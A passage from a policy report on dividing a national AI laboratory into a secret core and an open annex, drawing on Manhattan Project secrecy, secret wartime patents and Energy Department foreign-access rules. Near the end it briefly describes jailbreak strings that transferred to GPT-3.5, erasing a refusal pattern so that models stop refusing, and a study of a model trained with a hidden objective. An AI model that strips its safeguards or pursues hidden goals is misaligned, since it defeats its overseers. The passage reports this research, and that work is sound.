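If Szilard was right, the ban delayed one crucial idea by at most about nine months, and did so long before Groves took over. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021), a history of computing at Los Alamos, gives another possible reason for the American failure. Until the end of 1941 the American programme concentrated on slow neutrons, to find out whether it could produce the materials for a bomb at all. A bomb depends on fast neutrons, and Americans had done little work on how these spread through uranium before they received the British report. Both explanations could be true. Open discussion might have led someone to look at fast neutrons sooner,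 or the discussion might have stayed on reactors.

Szilard also believed that compartments had kept scientists from inventing better ways to separate uranium. He called both methods in use clumsy and thought it more likely than not that well-informed scientists would already have found faster and cheaper ones. This claim can't be checked, and Szilard partly conceded that when he said nobody could tell which methods they would have invented.

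His notes also give figures for other delays, such as four months lost to a badly chosen contractor and five on an experimental reactor. But he mostly blamed these on officials ignoring scientists' advice, which can happen in a laboratory with no secrets. Only some of the trouble came from separating the groups. He described a "question-answer game" between Chicago and DuPont, the chemical company that was building the Hanford reactors. If DuPont asked for a safe distance between reactors, the scientists made the most pessimistic assumptions they could and answered 10 miles. Had they worked on the whole problem, he wrote, they would have weighed safety against the men, materials and time required. If an annex and a core communicate only through written questions, the answers are likely to be similarly cautious.

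Szilard wrote during the events he described, which makes him a better witness than someone reminiscing decades later. But he was angry, and some of his forecasts were wrong. He gave the Hanford reactors hardly more than an even chance of running for a reasonable time, and they went on to make the plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb. Groves recalled in an interview with the Nuclear Museum that James Conant, a senior science official, had warned him that Szilard wanted scientists to run the project. Groves disliked Szilard enough to draft a letter in October 1942 asking the Attorney General to intern him as an "enemy alien". Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, stopped it with a hasty telegram, according to OSTI.

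Szilard wanted to keep results from Germany. In 1939 he was central to the first arguments over whether physicists should censor their own publications, as the historian Spencer Weart describes. But he complained when officials kept results from Urey.

### What the spies gave away

Soviet spies got the design of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos despite these security measures. At least three people there passed on secrets independently.

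Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, came to America with a British team after Britain had vouched for him. He worked in New York on a method for separating uranium, then moved to the theoretical division at Los Alamos in 1944. In 1950 he confessed to passing on secrets from both places, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

Theodore Hall worked on implosion experiments and passed what he knew about the method to the Soviet Union. He was 19 when he decided to do so, according to Nuclear Secrecy, a blog by the historian Alex Wellerstein. David Greenglass, an Army machinist who helped make moulds for the explosives, testified in 1951 that he had handed over sketches of the moulds.

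Narrower compartments would not have stopped Fuchs from giving away implosion, because he needed to understand it to do his job. Stricter rules might have kept him to one site, so that he could not report on both the bomb and the separation of uranium. Hall also needed to know about implosion, though perhaps less of the full design. Compartments already restricted Greenglass, a machinist, because technicians could not attend the colloquium. He gave away the part he worked on, but his sketches were much less useful than Fuchs's description. Compartments therefore seem to have reduced what a machinist could leak, but they did little to limit a theorist whose work was central to the design.

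If a laboratory divides a secret between two groups and a rival has a source in each, the rival may understand more of the secret than either group does.

A rule that admitted only citizens would have kept out Fuchs, but not Hall or Greenglass, both born in New York. It would also have excluded the rest of the British team and Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who advised Los Alamos under a false name. Suspicion also fell on the wrong people. After the war, Groves told David Lilienthal, who was taking over the nuclear programme for a civilian agency, that he had hired some people who might not be loyal. Wellerstein, in a different post on Nuclear Secrecy, guesses that Groves meant people like Szilard, Oppenheimer's brother Frank and the physicist Philip Morrison, and does not list any of the three spies.

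Someone who reviews secrets for release can become the best target. Feynman returned to Los Alamos after the war and needed a document on a Saturday, when the guarded library was locked. His colleague Frederic de Hoffmann, who was deciding which papers the laboratory could declassify, kept copies of all of them in nine filing cabinets in his office to save trips to the library. Feynman guessed the combination, which was based on the mathematical constant e and opened every cabinet. A tiered AI laboratory would need someone in de Hoffmann's role to review what leaves the core.

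### Eleven thousand secret patents

In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2022), the Duke economist Daniel Gross measured how secrecy affected inventors during the same war. He studied the roughly 11,200 patent applications that the US Patent Office ordered secret, about one in 25 of those filed. He left out Manhattan Project patents because they stayed secret long after the war, so his results cover inventions such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber.

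An inventor under a secrecy order could not get a patent or disclose the invention without permission. Breaking the order could mean two years in prison, and there was no appeal. Four agencies reviewed applications, and a recommendation from any one of them was enough to impose secrecy. Lifting an order required all four to agree, which took two to six months. Reviewers therefore tended to leave orders in place until the government cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

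This mass cancellation gave Gross a way to measure the effect, because an invention from 1940 might have stayed secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. Officials had picked the more important inventions to keep secret, so he couldn't simply compare secret patents with ordinary ones. He compared secret patents with ordinary ones of the same type and filing year, and checked whether the difference changed with the length of secrecy. He measured later invention by counting how often later patents cited each patent through 1979.

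For inventors outside the government's wartime research programme, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from citing patents filed three or four years afterwards, and then faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-up inventions, not as knowledge lost for good.

He found no such effect for the government's research contractors. They could ask permission to share a secret invention with other trusted firms, and they had a customer for it. His data don't show which of these mattered, but secrecy seems to have done less harm where people had some way to use and discuss the work.

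The firms that lost most had no government contract and few patents. Companies with a larger share of their patents in a field under secrecy were more likely to stop patenting in that field, a pattern that lasted until at least 1960. Gross also searched the product catalogues of DuPont, the largest American chemical manufacturer. About 10 percent of new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. The gap had disappeared by 1949.

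The secrecy orders also seem to have kept the inventions out of print. New technical words from the secret patents stayed rare in books and in other patents until 1945, then suddenly became more common. This doesn't show whether the orders kept the inventions from spies.

Patent citations are an imperfect measure, because examiners chose most of them and the Patent Office began printing them only in 1947. A secrecy order also separates one firm from the rest of the economy, whereas a compartment separates colleagues. Gross's results are therefore more useful for judging what outside companies and universities would lose if a national laboratory stopped publishing. They provide little evidence about how fast the people in its core would work.

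### How far the comparison goes

Los Alamos was the part of the Manhattan Project most like a frontier AI laboratory, because a modest number of researchers there had to combine ideas from several fields. Groves relaxed his rules at Los Alamos and kept them strict in the factories, which employed most of the workers. An operator at Oak Ridge could run a control panel without knowing what the plant made, but a researcher deciding which experiment to run next needs to know what others have tried. The project's success under strict compartments is therefore weak evidence that they would work for AI researchers.

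The government also funded the bomb and was its only buyer, so secrecy did not reduce sales, and rivals could not study the bomb itself before its first use. AI companies rely on revenue from the public, and rivals can study their products as soon as they are released.

The war made recruitment easier. Feynman at first refused to join, but changed his mind within minutes because he was afraid that Germany would get the bomb first. The Army could also assign soldiers to Los Alamos. Even so, Oppenheimer had to persuade scientists to leave other war research, and they objected to the early plan to make them officers under military command, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Secrecy also affected whom the project hired. Groves encouraged the wives of Los Alamos scientists to take jobs there because they needed no extra housing or investigation, as Lewis describes, and many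 did calculations by hand.

A scientist who hated Groves's rules had few places to go, because most research unrelated to the war had stopped and other war work was secret too. An AI researcher today can leave for a competitor, so planners can learn little from the Manhattan Project about how many people would quit under similar rules.

The Soviet Union could not use the stolen design until it had its own reactors and plants. These were enormous projects (Szilard put the expected cost of DuPont's plutonium plant alone at about $300 million), and the Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949, about four years after Fuchs described the American one. A thief would also need time to use a stolen AI training method, but could run stolen weights within days if it already had the computers.

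## How do existing government laboratories combine open and closed work?

The Energy Department and its predecessors have run secret and open research side by side for nearly 80 years. They mostly keep the two physically apart, with secret work in one building and open work in another. American and British codebreaking organizations let the same mathematician do both kinds of work in one week. Shared AI computing programs are newer and group users by the data they need. None of these arrangements has had to divide a single product between secret and open work, as a frontier AI laboratory would.

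### Fences and reviewers

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run nearly all of them. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia design and maintain nuclear weapons. Most of the others, such as Berkeley Lab and Jefferson Lab, do mainly unclassified science and let outside researchers use their particle accelerators, X-ray sources and supercomputers. Much of the open work is therefore done at different laboratories from the classified work.

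The weapons laboratories also separate open and classified work within their own sites. A person needs a clearance or an escort to enter the areas where staff handle classified information, and classified computers have their own networks. Livermore owns two supercomputers of the same design. El Capitan runs classified weapons simulations, and the smaller Tuolumne runs unclassified science. Researchers can develop a method on Tuolumne, and cleared colleagues can then use it on El Capitan. Staff can't move a result from El Capitan to an unclassified system until a reviewer decides that it reveals nothing classified.

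The Livermore Valley Open Campus is the clearest example of an annex. Livermore and Sandia's neighbouring California site set aside about 110 acres outside their high-security fences so that companies, universities and foreign scientists could work with laboratory staff without needing a clearance. The campus includes Sandia's Combustion Research Facility, which studies engines and flames and had already been receiving visitors for decades. Cleared staff can move between the campus and the secure areas, but their guests can't enter the secure areas.

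Weapons laboratories can combine open and closed work largely because the two involve different subjects. A weapons designer who spends the morning with a combustion chemist knows many secrets, but the chemist's questions about flames seldom touch them. In an AI laboratory, a visitor who asked why a model was learning slowly would be asking about the methods the closed core was meant to protect.

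Before a paper, talk or piece of software leaves a weapons laboratory, a trained reviewer checks it against written guides that list which facts are classified. Los Alamos labels approved material with a number beginning "LA-UR", for unlimited release. The guides reflect decades of decisions about which details of a weapon matter, so a reviewer can look up whether a particular dimension or temperature is secret. No such guide for AI training methods seems to be public. Anyone who wrote one would have to revise it constantly, because a method worth keeping secret might appear in published papers within six months.

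### Getting a foreign researcher through the gate

The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) sets the requirements for foreign nationals' access to the department's sites, information and technologies, even when none of it is classified. In it, the department acknowledges that it does much of its unclassified work with international partners but must also protect its assets.

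Berkeley Lab tightened its procedures in late 2025 and now has to process every foreign visitor through the department. Visitors from a country on the department's sensitive countries list need approval before they arrive, and new employees from those countries need it before they start work. The list has included India, Israel and Taiwan, and the department added South Korea in 2025. Berkeley Lab employees from a "country of risk", a smaller group that includes China and Russia, can't host visitors from countries on the sensitive countries list.

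The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, which explains an earlier version of the order, tells laboratories to consider whom a person works for as well as their nationality. If someone from an unlisted country is working on behalf of a university in a country of risk, laboratories must process that person as a national of a country of risk. A French physicist working for a Chinese university would therefore go through the Chinese procedure. This is more sensible than looking only at passports, but it doesn't help a Chinese citizen who has worked in California for ten years.

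Non-citizens at Berkeley Lab need a further review before they start work on certain unclassified subjects. Berkeley Lab's *Sensitive Subjects* lists anything under export control, research areas that the Energy Department's risk matrix restricts, and some information about energy infrastructure, nuclear material and weaknesses in computer systems. An AI annex would probably need a similar middle category. Work on a frontier model could suddenly move into that category if the Commerce Department again treated the model as controlled technology, as it did with Anthropic's models in June 2026.

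The rules can also apply to people who never visit a laboratory. According to Berkeley Lab, the department exempted universities doing fundamental research from late 2017 to December 2019, as long as the foreign researchers didn't use its facilities. It then revoked the exemption, and some of its offices and laboratories began writing the access requirement into contracts and grants. The requirement covered permanent residents as well as people on temporary visas. If a government AI laboratory paid universities to do annex work, the same paperwork might apply to them.

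Laboratories also have to end access when the reason for it ends, and they have sometimes failed to. An older audit by the department's inspector general, which Lobsenz reported in the trade publication *Defense Daily*, reviewed 27 foreign nationals at one laboratory and found that 14 no longer needed access to the site because their visits or collaborations were over. This is a small sample from one place, but the mistake is easy to make because, unlike a researcher who can't get in, one who still has access after finishing a project won't complain.

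### Mathematicians with two jobs

The Institute for Defense Analyses, an American nonprofit that works for the government, runs research centres in Princeton and La Jolla where mathematicians work on codes for the National Security Agency. Permanent researchers must be American citizens and hold a Top Secret clearance with access to intelligence compartments. Cleared academics join them for summer programmes.

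Britain's Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research divides open and closed work more explicitly. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, founded it with the University of Bristol in 2005. Its research fellows spend half their time on work that GCHQ directs and half on mathematics of their own choosing, which they publish. They need high-level security vetting, and the posts have generally gone to British citizens. The institute also supports conferences and doctoral students in unclassified mathematics.

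People move between open and closed work by changing desks, but the classified data stay where they are. Results can move into open work when a mathematician can state them as general mathematics that doesn't reveal whose codes the agency is attacking or how.

Neither institute seems to have published a comparison of its researchers' output with that of full-time academics, so most of the evidence is anecdotal. The geometer James Simons, who worked at the Princeton centre in the 1960s, recalled that he could spend about half his time on his own mathematics. During those years he wrote an important paper on minimal surfaces, the shapes that soap films take. Leonard Baum and colleagues at the same centre developed a way to infer a hidden sequence of events from the signals it produces. They published it as general statistics, and it became a standard tool in speech recognition.

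These successes show that a person can do secret work and good open work in the same period, but not how much Simons or Baum would have published at a university. People also remember these cases because they were exceptional.

Cryptography also gives a rough idea of how long a method stays secret, which Aschenbrenner and the defenders of an open programme disagree about. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found the encryption method now called RSA. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently four years later. Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret longer. IBM researchers knew about it by 1974 but kept quiet at the government's request, and outsiders didn't publish it until about 1990. Far more people work on AI today than worked on cryptography in the 1970s, so an AI method would probably stay secret for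 less time than either.

A tiered AI laboratory could copy the split job, with researchers dividing their week between the secure core and the open annex. This would help with recruitment, because researchers who can publish nothing for five years may struggle to get another research post. It would also be expensive, because a core that needed the equivalent of 300 full-time staff would require security clearances for 600 people if each spent half the week in the annex.

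The bigger problem is that the open and closed halves of the job would be too similar. A codebreaker can usually publish a theorem without giving away a cipher, because the sensitive part is the application, but in AI the general method is often the most valuable secret. A researcher who spent Monday to Wednesday improving the core's training recipe would have trouble keeping it out of their open work on Thursday, and reviewers would be most likely to block the best open ideas.

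### Shared computers

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the government's main funder of university science outside medicine, started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024. The pilot gives academics access to computing power, data and models they couldn't otherwise afford. Contributors include several agencies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

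Applicants to the open part must work at an American institution, but they don't have to be citizens. Those who use an Energy Department machine presumably must also follow its access rules. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead a secure part for research on sensitive data such as medical records. Its security is mainly meant to protect privacy, and ordinary users don't need a government clearance. Researchers typically run their programs where the protected data is kept and take out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues want staff to work with model weights in the same way.

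NSF would be badly placed to run anything closer to a core. Cole Donovan, who worked on research security in the White House science office, explains why in *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* (Donovan, 2026). The agency has no official who can classify new information as Secret or Top Secret, so if a researcher reports a discovery that might damage national security, NSF has to ask another agency to judge it. Donovan has been told that such reviews almost never happen. NSF also can't formally decide that a borderline result should stay open. The Energy Department can make both decisions itself, which is a good reason to prefer it as the home of a divided laboratory.

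The Genesis Mission brings the department's own resources together. President Trump ordered it on 24 November 2025 to transform scientific research with AI in fields including fusion, quantum science, semiconductors and biotechnology, according to the *Genesis Mission Letter One Pager* from the office of Rep. Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican. Wittman's *Letter to Secretary Wright in Support of the Genesis Mission* describes it as an integrated system linking the national laboratories, their supercomputers and large federal datasets with private partners.

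Trump's order also tells the Energy Secretary to set strict procedures for vetting and authorising users, and to make outside collaborators follow common rules on data, classification, privacy and export control. It leaves the details to the department and doesn't list excluded nationalities. A linked system needs such rules more than separate laboratories do, because one approved account might reach data that used to be spread across several sites.

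The laboratories have also brought a frontier model from an outside company into classified work. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for use by scientists at all three weapons laboratories. Venado moved to a classified network that year.

In this arrangement, OpenAI trains the model outside the government laboratory and delivers the finished weights to it. The scientists' classified questions and the model's answers stay inside the laboratory. Weapons scientists can use the model without knowing how it was trained, and without the people who trained it knowing anything about weapons. The disadvantage is that the model grows more out of date until OpenAI delivers a new one.

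Venado's arrangement is the reverse of what a national AI project would need. The classified side only uses the model, and the training methods remain with OpenAI, a private company whose staff mostly have no clearance. Venado does suggest that separating a model's development from its use is easier than separating two parts of its development.

### Pressure to close the open side

Congress used the annual defence bill to bar citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories (Ambrose, 2024, *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries*). The ban took effect on 15 April 2025.

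The text, now in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, has several exceptions. American citizens and permanent residents may still enter, as may people involved in nuclear inspections and in some exchanges on preventing the spread of weapons. The Energy Secretary may also admit an individual if he certifies to Congress at least 30 days beforehand that:

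- the visit serves the national security interest;
- the visitor will see no classified or restricted data;
- he has consulted other agencies about reducing the risks;
- a background review found no previously unreported link to the military or intelligence services of any of the four countries.

For an annex, the most important limit on the ban is that it covers only facilities, or parts of facilities, that directly support the department's nuclear weapons agency. The agency can still admit people to areas that do other work, so a Chinese scientist could, in principle, visit parts of the Livermore Valley Open Campus.

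The National Ignition Facility at Livermore is a harder case because scientists use its laser for both weapons research and basic science. According to Ambrose, the explanatory statement accompanying the bill said that officials could partition such facilities when deciding which areas the ban covered.

Eleven Republican senators then asked for a much wider ban, urging the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, on 13 January 2026 to stop giving Chinese nationals access to any national laboratory site, information or technology. Their letter, in *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, said that the department had approved about 3,200 Chinese nationals for access in fiscal year 2024, excluding permanent residents. The senators wanted the ban to protect the Genesis Mission, which they called "a modern-day Manhattan Project".

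The senators argued that vetting is not enough because there are too many applicants for the department's counterintelligence office to investigate properly, China hides people's ties to the Communist Party, and Beijing can force even a scientist with no such ties to hand over what they learned.

More investigators would help with the first problem, and better evidence would help with the second. The third is harder because no background check can rule out future pressure on someone's family, but the risk depends on what that person knows. A coerced physicist on an open project could pass on unpublished data or explain how an instrument works, although most of the findings would be published anyway. The senators did not say how many of the 3,200 worked on AI, or how many could have accessed anything Genesis needs to protect.

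They have a better argument about Genesis itself. If the mission puts data and models from many laboratories into one system, access at an open laboratory might become more useful to a spy. This is a reason to restrict access within the system. It would justify keeping people out of every building only if the department couldn't restrict access that way.

### What the department did

The Energy Department doesn't appear to have published a reply to the senators. Its best-known defence of foreign researchers is from June 2024, when the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a ban across all the laboratories. A spokesperson told Ambrose (2024), in *US Lawmakers Aim to Limit Citizens of China and Russia*, that the ban would have "a significant impact on our national laboratories", and that the department was explaining to Congress how foreigners contributed to its science and to American competitiveness.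 The department didn't estimate which projects would suffer. Citizens of China and Russia made up more than 8,000 of about 40,000 foreign users in fiscal year 2023.

The Biden White House objected to the narrower ban on the weapons laboratories. It said the laboratories already screened visitors, and that a ban would limit contact with Chinese and Russian experts on controlling biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The final law partly addresses the second objection by allowing an exception for such exchanges.

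The department has tightened its vetting. In December 2025, before the senators wrote, Jefferson Lab (2025) told researchers that the department had lengthened vetting for nationals of China, Russia and several other countries, and warned that this could affect visits, collaborations and events. In late February 2026 the department replaced its 1992 intelligence order with one that also covers insider threats and foreign access, and requires counterintelligence measures in contracts, according to GovWin IQ's *Updated DOE Intelligence Order Increases Contractor Responsibilities* (2026). The new order on foreign access followed on 31 March, 11 weeks after the senators' letter. The dates do not show whether the letter prompted it.

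In June, Cotton and Mike Lee, who chairs the Senate energy committee, wrote to Wright again that the department had "not substantially reduced this exposure". *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (2026), from Lee's office, lists about 1,900 short visits by Chinese nationals, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 people in formal employment for fiscal year 2025. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' shared facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

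Visits and assignments total 3,200, the same as the number of approvals for 2024. This supports the senators if both figures measure the same thing. The 2025 figures end in September, so they can't show the effect of anything the department did in 2026. The 5,000 is a count of uses, and one scientist might account for dozens of them.

A bill called the GATE Act would take the decision away from the department. The Senate version, U.S. Congress' *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), would restrict short-term visitors and "assignees", who have access for more than 30 days in a row. Lee's office said in June that Democrats on the energy committee were blocking it. In August the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reported on a House version that would also cancel approvals the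 department had already given.

| Measure | Nationalities | Where | Exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-laboratory ban, in the U.S. Code | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Non-public areas that directly support the nuclear weapons agency | Permanent residents, some treaty work, individual waivers with 30 days' notice to Congress | In force since April 2025 |
| Senators' request to Wright | China | Every national laboratory, including information and technology | None mentioned | Request to the department, January 2026 |
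| House GATE Act, as reported by the Washington Free Beacon | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba | All 17 national laboratories | Waivers where the benefits outweigh the risks, with a report to Congress within 30 days | Bill, August 2026 |

Donovan thinks shutting people out can backfire, because they take their ideas with them. His main example is Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, whom the United States detained and deported in the 1950s on suspicion of communist sympathies. Qian went on to build China's missile and space programmes. The case is extreme, and nobody knows how many excluded scientists gave China nothing of value, but it illustrates a risk the senators did not address.

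Donovan would classify information that needs protection and leave the rest open. He considers it incoherent to keep information in the open and expect China not to get it, and he warns against a growing grey area of unclassified but restricted work. He reports second-hand, from university officials, that the Energy Department is expanding that area to cover almost all basic research. Administrators who are unsure of the rules tend to choose the most cautious interpretation, and talented researchers can go elsewhere.

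His advice fits a physics laboratory better than an AI annex. Some AI work would be too sensitive to publish immediately but would lose its value within a year. Classifying it would exclude almost every foreign researcher to gain a few months of secrecy. A grey area may be unavoidable for such work, but the laboratory could at least set an end date for each restriction.

### One product, two sides

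A frontier model project could adopt several Energy Department practices more or less unchanged: fences, separate networks, approval of foreign researchers by project, and the rule that cleared staff may visit the open area but guests may not enter the closed one. It would also face the same political risk. Annex staff from China might lose access after a year on a project because of a letter or a vote in Congress, even if nothing in the annex was secret. A planner who wanted those researchers would do better to put the annex in a university or an independent institute, though federal money could bring the access rules there too, as Berkeley Lab's experience shows.

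The way the department divides the research itself would work poorly for frontier AI. The department can put weapons design in Livermore's closed area and combustion on the open campus because neither needs much from the other from day to day. The stages of building a frontier model, however, share one recipe and one set of weights. An open campus for AI could study older models and publish freely, but its researchers would be cut off from the newest model, where the questions they want to answer often arise.

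The National Ignition Facility is only an apparent exception. Weapons scientists and academics can share its laser because the laser itself is not secret. Livermore can describe it publicly and classify particular experiments and their results, so academics can use it without learning what weapons scientists did with it. In an AI laboratory, the equivalent of the laser is the model, which is what the core exists to protect.

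*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, proposes a Commerce Department laboratory that would avoid the problem by leaving frontier training to companies. It would test existing models, study how they work and help to set standards. It could do much of its security testing without classified information, but some staff might need clearances for tasks such as checking whether a model could leak particular secrets. A pilot with dozens of staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A contractor would run the laboratory, as at the Energy Department's laboratories, so it could pay more than the civil service. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the government's usual pay cap, and senior researchers at least five times as much.

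Such a laboratory could separate cleared and uncleared staff the way existing laboratories do, because the two groups would be working on different questions. But it would depend on companies for its models, so the weights and training methods would be only as secure as the companies made them.

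## What could an uncleared annex do, and what would it give away?

An annex would have plenty to work on, because anyone can download AI models only a few months behind the best closed ones. Managing its relations with the core would be harder, because outsiders could learn what the core was doing from the help it asked for, and annex researchers might leave if officials classified their best results or denied them access to the newest models.

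### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can run an open-weight model, examine its internals and train it further, because its developer has published the weights. Annex researchers could therefore do nearly everything with such a model that core staff do with a secret one.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on an index that combines many benchmarks, then found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag grows to six months if the open model has to score higher outright, rather than close enough that chance could explain the difference.

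The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones, and that companies don't always release their best models. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares results on private and public tests and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag also depends on the subject. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for hacking ability. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for earlier models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

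Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In Epoch's data from May, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 152, against 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored 141. An annex the American government built partly to protect secrets from China might therefore do much of its research on Chinese models, and would have to consider whether their developers had planted anything in them.

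The short lag makes the annex more useful but weakens the case for the core. If outsiders can download an equally good model within four to seven months, the core's secrecy protects a lead of about that long. Aschenbrenner and the defenders of an open programme disagree about how long secret methods stay valuable. The lag is a rough guide to that too, though a rival can match a model's performance without finding the same methods.

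However, the lag reflects today's loose security. Companies sell access to their models, so rivals can train on the answers, and researchers take methods with them when they change jobs. A sealed core that sold nothing might stay further ahead. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if a model had a dangerous capability that no open model yet had.

### What the annex could work on

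The table lists six kinds of work that an annex could do without the core's secrets.

| Work | Access it needs | What annex staff would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of how models learn and how to control them | Published results and small models | Which problems are holding up the newest models |
| Interpretability and safety methods | The full weights of open models | Behaviour that appears only in the newest models |
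| Designing evaluations | Queries to several models | Versions without safeguards, and the most dangerous transcripts |
| Data work | Public data and small training runs | The core's own filters and mixtures |
| Hardware efficiency | Chips, open models and published software | The core's architecture |
| Scientific applications | Queries to a strong model, and data from the field | Little except the newest abilities |

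The White House (2025) already asks agencies to support much of this as fundamental research. Its priorities for fiscal year 2027 include new AI architectures, techniques that need less data, interpretability, ways to control and steer AI systems, and resistance to attack.

Safety research on open models can point to weaknesses in closed ones, but someone still has to test the closed models. In 2023 a team led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University searched for strings of text that would make open-weight models answer harmful requests. The same strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose weights the team did not have, but rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2.

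Interpretability works similarly. In 2024, researchers studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusals depended largely on a single pattern in each model's internal numbers. When they erased the pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. An annex could have done this work, and core staff could then have looked for the same pattern in a secret model.

Evaluation design is perhaps the easiest work to share. Princeton researchers led the development of SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs, and the leading companies adopted it as a standard measure of coding ability. Annex staff could write a similar test and give it to the core, whose staff would run it on the secret model and decide how much of the result to send back. But if the annex published every question, developers could train their models on the answers, so the annex would need to keep some tests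 secret.

Efficiency work raises a harder problem, because competitors can use the published methods too. In 2022, Stanford researchers published FlashAttention, which runs the attention mechanism faster by moving less data around inside the chip. The following year, another Stanford group published direct preference optimization, a simpler way to tune a model on people's judgements, which Meta later used for its Llama 3 models. An annex could have produced both, and American companies gained from them, but every Chinese developer could use them from the day they came out. The core would have gained an advantage only if it applied them faster or had more computers to run them on.

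Americans would probably be better off if Chinese developers used safety methods too. A reasonable annex would therefore work mostly on safety, evaluation and science, and its staff would consider more carefully whether to publish cheaper ways to train models. This conflicts with the White House's list, which includes high-performance techniques of the kind Aschenbrenner wants to keep secret.

Research that uses only open models can still produce dangerous results. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Open models can also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's systems breached it. Annex managers would need their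 own rules about dangerous results.

Some research would remain out of the annex's reach. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers found as many as 34 million patterns inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's current models, and many of them corresponded to recognisable ideas such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Only Anthropic could have done this, because nobody else had the model's weights. Outsiders could later apply the method to open models.

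Other work is out of reach only because of its cost. Google DeepMind trained more than 400 models for a 2022 study of how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. Few universities could pay for that, but a government annex with enough computers could do it. A 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions found that only about one in ten had access to Nvidia's H100, then a leading AI chip. Good computers might attract researchers to an annex more than a copy of any secret model would.

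### Experiments on a model you can't hold

Structured access is a middle way between publishing a model and denying outsiders any access. Outsiders can query the model, or submit experiments that the owner runs on it, but never receive the weights. Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, described the idea under this name in 2022.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is a simple version. The company reviews researchers' proposals and has offered up to $1,000 of credit to use its models through the ordinary public interface. Researchers can't see a model's internal numbers or remove its safeguards, and OpenAI decides which models stay available. In March 2023 it gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a coding model that about 100 academic papers had used. After researchers complained, it kept Codex available to them through the programme. An annex that depended on the core's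 model could lose months of work if the core withdrew it.

The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University runs with a $9 million grant from the National Science Foundation, allows much deeper experiments. A researcher writes a short program that records or changes the numbers inside a model, sends it to the service's computers, and gets back the result. Many researchers can share one copy of a model that is too large for their own machines.

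But the service hosts only open-weight models, so nobody has a reason to steal them through it. For a secret model, core staff would have to check each program and limit the results it returned. An SL5-style limit on outgoing data would rule out most full recordings of the model's workings. If the core's machines had no outside connection, someone would have to carry the programs in and the approved results out.

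Auditors with only query access may miss serious problems. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are too few to prove much, and the successful ones may have been more skilled, but the result suggests that annex staff who can only query a model would make poor auditors of the core. It also suggests that outsiders need the training data, which a laboratory would be very reluctant to share.

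Epoch's estimate suggests a way to ease this. If open models match the closed ones of four to seven months ago, a year-old closed model can probably do little that a downloaded one can't. The core could open each of its models to deeper experiments after a fixed delay, except any with a dangerous ability that open models still lacked. This would give annex staff an American model with known origins. The older model's internals could reveal training methods still in use, so the core would have to review the model's design as well as its abilities.

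### The rule that leaves fundamental research open

A government-funded annex would come under National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985. He directed that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". The directive covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, but not proprietary research or the design and production of industrial products. If national security required controlling federally funded research, officials were to classify it.

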